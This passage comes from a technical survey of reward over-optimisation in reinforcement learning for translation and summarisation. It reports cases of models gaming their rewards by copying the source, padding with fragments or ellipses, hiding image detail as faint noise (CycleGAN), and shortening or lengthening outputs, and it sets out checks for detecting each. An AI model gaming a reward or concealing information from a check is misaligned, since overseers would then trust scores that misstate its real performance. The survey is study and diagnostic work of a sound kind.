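English BLEU first rose and then fell in all the joint runs except those with a fixed sender. The researchers think the sender was at first adapting from TED talks to captions, which helped in both languages. A check early in training would have shown both scores improving.

### Translating out and back

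If the receiver translates back into the original language, the game needs no reference translations, because the source sentence is the correct answer. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016) used this idea to train models in both directions. Its feedback combined the error in reconstructing the source with a language model's score for the intermediate translation.

Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to languages with few translated texts. One NLLB model translates an English sentence $x$ into the target language and then translates the result back into English as $\hat{x}$. The model trains with GRPO on the reward

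$$R = \lambda_1\,\text{chrF++}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda_2\,\text{BLEU}(\hat{x}, x)$$

BLEU's penalty on paraphrases matters less here, because the aim is to recover the original sentence.

The weakness is that the formula doesn't score the intermediate text. If the model copies the English sentence instead of translating it, then copies it again when translating back, $\hat{x}$ equals $x$ and the reward is perfect. QE metrics can also overrate copies of the source, but that is an error in the metric. Here the score is correct, and the task allows copying.

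A model can also hide the source in something that looks like a proper translation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an image example that Chu and colleagues reported in 2017. CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and its training rewarded faithful reconstruction. A map has far less detail than a photograph, so CycleGAN stored the missing detail as faint noise in plain areas of the map.

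Attia and Fikri's reward has no term against copying. They use a KL penalty, but weaken it by periodically replacing its reference model with the current one. They also look for copied and repeated text, score the translations with language models of the target languages, and compare them with human references that the training never uses. This last check is the most informative, because a copied English sentence would share little with an Aymara reference and almost nothing with a Russian one. These are the chrF++ scores for translation out of English:

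| Target language | Smaller model: before | Smaller model: after | Larger model: before | Larger model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.96 | 26.01 | 28.70 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.50 | 49.41 | 50.74 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.78 | 24.73 | 26.81 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.68 | 50.10 | 54.21 |

All eight scores rose, so copying can't have become dominant. COMET for Russian also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, and the language models assigned slightly higher probabilities to the translations in all four languages. In a later version of the study with two more languages, fluency fell slightly for one of them, Bhojpuri. The researchers also report higher BERTScores for most of the reconstructed English sentences, but copying or a private code would also improve the reconstructions, so this isn't evidence against either.

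The examples suggest that much of the gain came from fewer omissions. Before training, the larger model translated "Sounds great to me, I'm so excited! What is the horse's name?" into Russian as a question about the names of horses and left out the rest. The trained model translated all of it. A return translation can't recover a sentence that the first translation omitted, so the reward strongly discourages omissions. The reward is less reliable on details. Another Russian translation changed a place that was "not a forest either" into one that was also a forest.

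Attia and Fikri don't explain why the model never learned to copy. They describe training it on the return translation, which may be why. If the updates don't directly reward the outward translation, it changes only because both directions share the same weights, and the incentive to copy is weak. The runs were also fairly short (8,000 steps), and the scores were still rising when they ended. In the French–English–German game, the English improved before it declined, so these results don't rule out a later decline.

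Replacing the overlap scores with BLEURT caused a collapse in Central Aymara. BLEURT scores for the reconstructed English rose while chrF++ for the translations into Aymara fell sharply. Yan and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained models on BLEURT to translate into English, but the Aymara result shows that scoring English text is not enough to make BLEURT a safe reward.

Other recent systems build protection against over-optimisation into the reward. *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning* (2026) translates whole documents into another language and back, and filters out copies and passages in the wrong language before scoring reconstruction and fluency. *Learning to Translate by Translating* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on meaning to stabilise the loop. *DuPO* (2026) divides a task's input into known and unknown parts and trains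 the model to reconstruct only the unknown part from its output and the known part. It reports an average gain of 2.1 COMET points across 756 translation directions.

Some teams train without reference translations or translation back into the source language. *TRANS-ZERO* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines a search over candidate translations with preference training, using only untranslated text. In *SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scores its own translations. After training on 13,000 untranslated examples, it outperformed a general model more than four times its size on translation between English and Chinese, and adding COMET to the reward improved it further. Self-scoring avoids the copying shortcut of a round trip, but the reward is again an estimate of quality, subject to any errors the model makes in scoring.

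## Evidence from summarisation

Summarisation models show the same pattern as translation models, with one score rising during training while others fall. But a fall in overlap with the reference is harder to interpret in summarisation, because a summariser chooses what to say as well as how to say it. Suppose a post makes six points worth mentioning and a summary has room for three. Two writers who choose at random will share only 1.5 points on average. ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, does not distinguish a different selection from different wording or a mistake.

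Length is also less constrained in summarisation than in translation. He et al. could reject translations that were unusually long or short for their source, but a good summary of a long article may have one sentence or five. A reward that slightly favours long or short outputs can therefore change a summariser's output more than a translation system's.

### ROUGE as the reward

A model can exploit an overlap score when that score is the reward. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the policy gradient to train a summariser on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The baseline was the score of the model's greedy summary of the same article. They also trained a version that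 minimised a weighted sum of the policy-gradient loss and the ordinary supervised loss.

Five raters scored the summaries of each of 100 test articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE and supervised | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

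Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. ROUGE-2 also rose by almost a point, although it was not the reward, so checking another overlap score would not have revealed the problem.

For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, the ROUGE-only model's summary started with two sentences copied almost word for word from the article, then broke into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and ended with the single words "In" and "And". It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44 for the mixed model's summary and 42 for the supervised model's.

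The formula for ROUGE suggests why sentence fragments can raise the score. The table reports F1 scores, which equal $2m/(c+r)$ for $m$ matching words, a summary of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words. Adding a word raises this score on average if its chance of matching exceeds $m/(c+r)$, which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 39, a word needs only about a 20% chance, and a common word like "in" may well match that often. Paulus and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their observation that the truncated sentences came mostly at the end. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

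Mixing in supervised training restored readability but not necessarily accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the same article said Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense, and neither rating directly measured whether a summary was true. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excludes the ROUGE-only model from its score comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

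*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) reports higher ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores from a reward that combined ROUGE with a measure of logical agreement with the reference than from ROUGE alone. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewards for good English also improved the German.

### Raters who preferred copying

A reward model trained on human choices avoids ROUGE's faults but can learn the raters' mistakes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the summariser with a KL penalty. The raters kept judging new summaries during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, so it was much less likely to become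 outdated as the policy changed than the fixed reward model in RIVAL's first round.

The result was a model that mostly copied. These are the figures for the version trained on 60,000 human choices, with the supervised model's figures in brackets where the comparison is useful:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Preferred to the supervised model | 97% | 80% |
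| Preferred to the human reference | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Average ROUGE | 11.2 (11.9) | 28.7 (31.1) |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 (8) | 29 (19) |

ROUGE fell slightly while human approval rose a great deal, but this drift may not have been harmless, because the same raters slightly preferred the opening sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found it worrying that their model beat the human references so easily. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and they suspect that some raters checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

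Copying did keep the summaries true, as the last row shows, so the raters' preference had some basis. Later evidence also suggests that they were right to rank the news references lower. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their raters much more closely, and those raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference. The team examined 20 cases with an especially large gap between the two ratings. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 references contained information not in the article.

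On Reddit posts, however, Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries copied from the opening of the post did poorly with their raters, whereas Ziegler's raters had preferred them to the reference summaries 97% of the time. Stiennon's team had filtered the posts for quality, which may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from how carefully the raters judged. The reliability of human ratings therefore depends on how well raters are instructed and checked.

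### Human preference at increasing KL divergence

Stiennon and colleagues collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored their work until they agreed with the researchers in 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). They then used PPO, with a KL penalty against the supervised model, to train GPT-3-style policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

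People preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones. Copying doesn't explain the preference this time, because by the team's measure of overlap with the post, the larger trained model copied 46% of its word pairs and the supervised model of the same size copied 49%.

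To test how far they could optimise the reward, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually human preference fell as the reward rose. Gao and colleagues later fitted curves of this shape using a large reward model as the judge. The summarisation result is more direct evidence of over-optimisation because the judges were people.

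The team published summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for their final models, which people liked. For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It continued with three question marks, a complaint about "negatively effecting" his fitness, and a rude demand to change this "policy". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent ended similarly. Unlike the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, each summary still gave the rough gist of its post, so a check for identical outputs would have missed them.

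Tests of the final reward models suggest where the pleas for help may have come from. The team took references from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, compared with 26% for the larger one. But the larger model sometimes rewarded repetition, scoring a post's title written twice above the title written once in 42% of cases.

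Stiennon and colleagues also used ROUGE as an optimisation target. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, using either ROUGE or a reward model. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE, even though ROUGE scores were based on the human reference summary and the reward models' scores were not.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a human rater about which of two summaries of the same post was better. Guessing would score 50%. The same model wrote both summaries, as happens in training, so easy posts and weak models can't inflate the figures.

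| Judge | Supervised model's summaries | Trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Longer summary wins | 57% | 56% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Another human rater | 71% | 60% |

Some of the decline reflects a harder task, since the human raters also agreed with each other less often about the trained model's summaries. But the reward model still matched the raters, while ROUGE did no better than chance. Among the summaries the trained model was likely to write, a higher ROUGE score did not indicate a better summary, so a moderate fall in ROUGE from that point would be almost no evidence of a worse one.

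### Length as a shortcut

Choosing the longer summary predicted human preferences as well as ROUGE did on the supervised model's summaries, and better than ROUGE on those from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model overvalued length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 66% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%.

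The trained summarisers wrote longer summaries, so some of their success may have come from length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the policies involved and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the preference for the larger model over the references by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over supervised training. Whether that third counts as a real improvement depends on the task, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the trained models improved most on coverage.

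The shortcut can account for much more of the gain in other tasks. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied two question-answering datasets and one dialogue dataset. They grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. With length held constant, only 2% of the reward gain remained on the WebGPT questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

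They then discarded the reward model and trained with PPO on length alone, using the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the answer has the target length $L$. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the supervised model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward. In the other two settings the length reward did slightly better than the learned one.

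Any bias the judges had towards length can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight supervised WebGPT answers produced longer answers than the length-trained model did, but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helps by discouraging repetition, so that the model lengthens its answers by adding detail instead. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

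Removing the length bias from the reward model proved difficult. For WebGPT, balancing the training data by length eliminated the correlation between reward and length but also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. This drop suggests that the model had learned little from its data except length.

### Factual consistency as the reward

A reward can also push length in the opposite direction. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) wanted summaries that say only what the article supports. Their reward was the log-probability that a classifier assigns to *entailment* (the summary follows from the article). They weighted this reward by $1-\alpha$ and the usual KL penalty against the supervised model by $\alpha$.

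The main dataset was XSum, which treats the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained to imitate these reference summaries learns to add unsupported facts.

The team trained 11-billion-parameter models with a weak KL term ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$), using a lower sampling temperature for the stronger one. For 100 articles, three people judged each summary. The last three columns show how often they said that the article supported everything in the summary, that the summary captured the main point, and that it was concise.

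| Summary | Entailment | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens | Supported | Main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Stronger KL term | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weaker KL term | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Human reference | | | | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The model with the lowest ROUGE score had the best ratings on all three questions. People judged fewer than a quarter of the references to be fully supported by the article, so a model that stopped inventing details was bound to lose overlap with them. The large improvement in ratings is stronger evidence for harmless drift than the translation experiments, where raters saw little change after BLEU fell.

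The gain in reward was also mostly real. The classifier accepted 95% of the best model's summaries, while people accepted only 57%. But it had overestimated by a similar amount at the start, so its estimate of the improvement, 31 percentage points, was close to the 29 points that people found. The team examined 39 unsupported summaries from the best model, and 28 contained small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. The classifier had accepted most of these 28, so further training on its reward would have had little effect on such errors.

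The improvement came with some loss of detail. The team looked at 60 summaries whose classifier label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. One summary originally said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death, and the later version left out the suspected crime. The team didn't ask raters how much detail a summary kept, so the ratings can't show whether readers would miss what was dropped.

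With the stronger KL term, the same incentive led a summariser with 220 million parameters to cut its summaries to about half the length of the references, which raised its entailment rate. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, trained with the same settings, hardly changed length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can satisfy the reward in better ways. They also suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a low probability, which makes the KL term more effective.

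### Where the faults in a reward come from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) report a more extreme version of this failure in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a summariser to write one summary that was faithful to every article in a group, using a faithfulness classifier as the reward. More than 90% of the summariser's outputs were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier had not learned how to score anything shorter.

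Pang and colleagues trace such failures to three properties of the data behind a reward: missing cases (as here), systematic labelling errors and accidental correlations. They tested labelling errors with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy had to complete a partly filled grid, and the reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids. In that training data, 500 invalid grids were labelled as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new data of the same kind. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, compared with 74.7% for a model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid. Mislabelling one grid in 2,000 was enough to cause this because the errors all favoured grids ending in 7.

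A Chinese-to-English translation run went wrong because of an accidental correlation between ellipses and the absence of error marks. The reward scored each word by how likely professional raters were to have marked it as an error, and the raters had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the supervised model. In another run, the model inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense, as in countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence".

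The team also trained on BLEURT, using the same German–English benchmark as the 2023 PPO run. The BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of very long inputs became increasingly repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained few long or repetitive translations, and BLEURT gave the most repetitive translations about the same average score (42.7) as the least repetitive (42.3). Gulcehre and colleagues said that PPO exploited BLEURT on this benchmark but did not explain how, and repetition is one plausible way.

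### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging them should help, as it did when Google combined translation metrics. Suppose that each of $k$ reward models gives a summary of quality $q$ the score $q + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $b$ is an error they all share and $\varepsilon_i$ is a model's own. Their average is

$$\bar{r} = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \varepsilon_i$$

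With five models whose own errors are independent and equally large, the typical size of the last term falls by 55%, but $b$ stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward, which includes any bias the models share.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models on Reddit posts and XSum. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they gave the top score to different summaries more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased disagreement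 between reward models because each policy adapted to the particular reward model it was trained against.

Ensembles of five reward models selected better summaries of Reddit posts than single reward models did. At the largest reward model size, summaries selected by a single model beat the supervised model's output 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles with separate pretraining also showed the least over-optimisation. Other models, not people, made all of these judgements. Over-optimisation appeared smaller when the judge had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model without that training.

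No ensemble removed the faults that its reward models shared. After a model was trained on the average of five reward models, its summaries of Reddit posts were twice as long as before, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post had also doubled. People's choices in the training data favoured longer summaries only slightly, and training had greatly amplified that preference. On XSum, where the reward was factual consistency, summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. An ensemble helped little there, and Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because saying less was a simple way to score well on all the reward models.

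## How to tell over-optimisation from a harmless change

A single score can't show whether a model has over-optimised its reward, but a series of checks can usually narrow down the explanations. The quickest checks run automatically during training, while blind human evaluation can take weeks. Nearly all the checks compare the trained model with its starting model on the same source sentences, because an alarming figure may have been just as high before training.

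### Automatic checks during training

The length ratio is the total length of the outputs divided by that of the references, or of the source sentences if there are no references. Standard BLEU programs print it along with the brevity penalty and the four n-gram precisions. Suppose BLEU falls from 30 to 22 and the outputs were originally as long as the references. If padding or repetition caused the whole fall, the outputs must now be about 36% longer. If missing text caused it and the precisions haven't changed, they must be about 24% shorter. If the ratio has moved by only 2 or 3%, neither is the main cause, though the outputs may still contain invented content that replaces real content of the same length. A change in length isn't always harmful, since the best reward that Liu and colleagues tried made translations shorter and raised BLEU.

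Wrong-language outputs share almost nothing with the reference, so they would have to make up about 27% of the total to cause the same fall. Someone reading 20 random translations would then have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one. Language identification programs automate this check, but they make mistakes. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) flagged any system for which such a program detected the wrong language in more than 10% of outputs. Thirteen systems were flagged for Serbian in Latin script, mostly in error, because the program confused Serbian with Croatian and Bosnian. The problem was more substantial for Marathi, where some outputs contained a lot of Hindi. Because of these detection errors, a rise in the rate of detected wrong-language outputs since the start of training is more informative than the rate itself.

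The copying rate is the share of an output's four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The reward for copying depends on the metric. Kocmi and colleagues submitted the untranslated source text as a translation to CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi. The copy scored 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human reference, and copying the first quarter of a text lowered the score as much as omitting that quarter. But xCOMET gave an English paraphrase a nearly perfect score in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. A paraphrase in the source language shares fewer word sequences with the source than a copy does, so language identification is more likely than the copying rate to catch it.

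Counting how often the most common output appears across different source sentences is enough to detect a universal translation. This would have immediately revealed the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded. It would miss summaries that all end with a similar plea for advice, but counting the most common final phrases might find them.

Diversity is the variety among several translations sampled for one sentence. It often falls in reinforcement learning because the model becomes more certain, which can be harmless. A sharp fall is still a useful warning of instability. In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' long Tibetan run, the candidate translations for each sentence began to score almost the same before the model collapsed.

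The KL divergence from the starting model shows how much the outputs have changed, not whether they have got worse, so no fixed limit works everywhere. It is more useful in combination with the reward. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward among translations of one sentence, the tilted distribution implies that the best gain available for a small divergence $K$ is about

$$\Delta R \approx \sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$$

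If $\sigma_r$ is 6 points and $K$ is 0.5, an efficient run gains about 6 points. A run with the same values that gains only 1 point has changed the model's outputs mostly in ways that don't raise the reward, which suggests noise or instability more than effective exploitation of the reward. This comparison follows from the theory, but the translation studies have not tested it as a diagnostic.

### Curves of reward and held-out metrics

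The next step is to score saved checkpoints with several metrics that training doesn't use and plot them beside the reward. A plot against training steps shows when a change happened, and one against KL divergence makes it easier to compare runs with different learning rates. Plotting against KL divergence still doesn't allow a fair comparison between best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

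If the reward rises while every held-out score falls, over-optimisation is likely. If only the overlap metrics fall, the model may just have changed its wording. If the reward hardly moves while other scores fall, training may be unstable. Plotting these scores can show where quality peaks. The best evidence for this comes from summarisation, where human preference rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. That peak was measured with human judgements, and automatic held-out metrics can miss a peak if they share the reward's faults.

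Averages can also hide a collapse, as they did in He and colleagues' experiments, so each language direction and each component of a combined reward needs its own curve. A metric used to pick the best checkpoint is no longer held out, because choosing the highest of many scores tends to favour checkpoints that the metric overrates.

### Why one held-out metric is not enough

A common precaution is to train on one learned metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested how far this helps. They sampled 20 translations of each sentence from Tower-V2-7B, a language model built for translation, and used MBR decoding to choose among them with different metrics. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

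| Translations chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

For one language pair, choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by more than a point and lowered BLEU by more than four. CometKiwi and MetricX also showed an improvement, but BLEURT showed a slight loss. For the other three language pairs, the learned metrics all agreed, while the overlap metrics fell each time. Ordinarily, a gain of one COMET point would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high for translations that COMET selected.

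Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to choose outputs, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the smaller model was kept and outputs were chosen by COMET, the two metrics still agreed for about 63% of sentences. Disagreement was only a little more common, but in almost every case COMET rose while chrF fell, which happened in about a third of all sentences. Even sentences with no change in chrF gained nearly 2 COMET points on average. Choosing by BLEURT inflated COMET similarly, but by less.

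Those translations had no human ratings, so the team couldn't use them to tell how much of the COMET gain was real. They turned to WMT 2024 data, which had human scores and included a larger Tower model that used COMET to choose its outputs. They compared this model and GPT-4 with four systems that had not used COMET. COMET overrated the Tower model's advantage relative to the human scores, much as it had relative to chrF.

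The problem also occurs when the judge is a language model. On Chinese-to-English translation, choosing translations by their ratings from Prometheus 2 raised the average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, also rated these translations slightly higher than those from greedy decoding, so scores from two judges can both rise while other kinds of metric fall. Both judges are early models of this type, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who trains on a judge's ratings still needs a different way to evaluate the result.

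Interference was milder when Pombal and colleagues used a metric only to select training data. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 of 10 million sentence pairs. Selecting the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved every other metric. They expect interference to be stronger when a metric is used to select outputs directly than when it affects them through a model's weights. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which also acts through the weights but uses the metric at every update, so the filtering result offers little reassurance about it.

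### Correcting an inflated metric

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It estimates what COMET would normally have given a translation with the same scores on other metrics:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET to choose or train. The main experiment used Tower-V2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
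3. Fit a model that predicts COMET from the other four scores. The team used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score every system's translations with the other four metrics and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

Suppose a translation has a COMET score of 90, but translations whose other scores are similar usually have a COMET score of 87. Its adjusted score is 87.

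The test used 11 language pairs from WMT 2024. The Tower system had ranked first in all of them on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of agreement with human rankings. Every comparison is between Tower and another system.

| Score used for ranking | Against all systems | Against GPT-4, Claude and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
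| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made no practical difference in the comparison against all systems, and it gained only 0.007 against the three strong rivals. Replacing COMET with any one of the other learned metrics was slightly worse than keeping it, even though COMET had chosen the translations. A version of MINTADJUST that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656 in the first column. This is more encouraging, but the variants were compared on the same test data, so the best result probably overstates how well the method works.

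chrF did badly here because it tends to mark down translations that COMET has selected, and people liked the Tower system better than its chrF scores would suggest. Pombal and colleagues note that overlap metrics may be biased against such systems. So the two kinds of metric can err in opposite directions, with the learned metric overstating the gain and the overlap metric overstating the loss.

The experiment covers one tuned system and one interfering metric. A model trained with reinforcement learning may also produce outputs unlike any in the regression's data, such as padded or wrong-language text, and the regression would have no basis for scoring them. If the four other metrics share the fault, the adjusted score will have it too.

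### Comparing the two models sentence by sentence

For each source sentence, a developer can calculate how much the reward and chrF or smoothed BLEU changed between the starting model and the trained one. Ordinary BLEU is too often zero on single sentences. Each change is divided by its standard deviation to put both on one scale, and the sentences are then sorted by the reward change minus the overlap change. Those with the largest reward gains and overlap losses come first. They will include both good paraphrases and exploits, so someone who knows both languages has to read them, ideally without knowing which model wrote which translation. A fault that training exploits should recur in many of them. The sentences at the bottom of the list show what kind of translation the reward penalises.

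Reading the translations on which the two metrics disagree most can reveal a fault but not how common it is. Shu and colleagues' 40 hand-picked translations had this limitation. Reading a random sample of the same size would show roughly how common the fault is. Sorting by disagreement also misses errors that neither metric detects, such as a single wrong digit.

Some disagreement between metrics is normal. Kocmi and colleagues used five metrics to rank the WMT 2025 systems on each paragraph, then divided each ranking into tenths. For 24% of translations, the metrics differed by at least six tenths. Copying and wrong-language output explained little of this disagreement. A long list of disagreements is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation unless it is much longer than the list for two ordinary models, or the same error keeps appearing.

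A language model can extend the reading to a whole test set by comparing pairs of translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tried this on about 200 source texts each for English to Chinese and English to Russian, with eight human-rated translations of each text. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with human rankings, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order as people ranked them minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The best learned metric reached 5.2% for Chinese and 8.6% for Russian, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 23.1% and 30.8%.

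LLM judges can prefer a translation because of where it appears in the prompt, so Wu and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. For Chinese, the verdict changed for about 13% of pairs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and for about half with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping the order takes little effort and quickly shows whether a judge is usable, but it can't reveal a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer translations.

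Learned metrics also did poorly on single paragraphs in *In the Blind* (2026), where MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET each matched human preferences between two translations only 56–58% of the time. Reinforcement learning relies on this kind of comparison. Averaging over a test set cancels much of the noise, so a metric can rank whole systems fairly well and still be a poor guide to which of eight translations to reinforce.

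### New references, planted errors and a second reward model

If BLEU fell because the model stopped sharing one translator's habits, the drop should be much smaller against differently worded references. To test this, a translator can reword the references freely without changing their meaning, and BLEU can then be computed for the model before and after training against both versions. "The city built a new bridge in 2019" scores 0 against the stiff reference in the earlier example, but 100 against a reference worded the same way. If the trained model loses eight points against the original references and almost nothing against the reworded ones, rewording explains most of the fall. A similar loss against both makes damage more likely but doesn't prove it, since each new reference is also only one possible wording.

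In a stricter version, a translator corrects each output with as few changes as possible. Harmless rewording needs no correction, so the number of edits measures damage more directly. The translator has to correct both models' outputs, because references made by correcting only the starting model's translations would favour that model.

A developer can test the reward itself by planting errors in good translations from the trained model. The developer deletes a clause, changes a number, adds an invented sentence or switches the language, then counts how often the reward gives the damaged version the higher score. Such tests showed that the 2023 version of MetricX favoured doubled translations. But they find only the faults that someone thought to test, and the repaired version still missed doubling when a label separated the copies. Metric developers keep adding cases. The 2026 conference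 programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes an audit of how metrics treat omissions and additions, and a set of test cases on refusals to translate.

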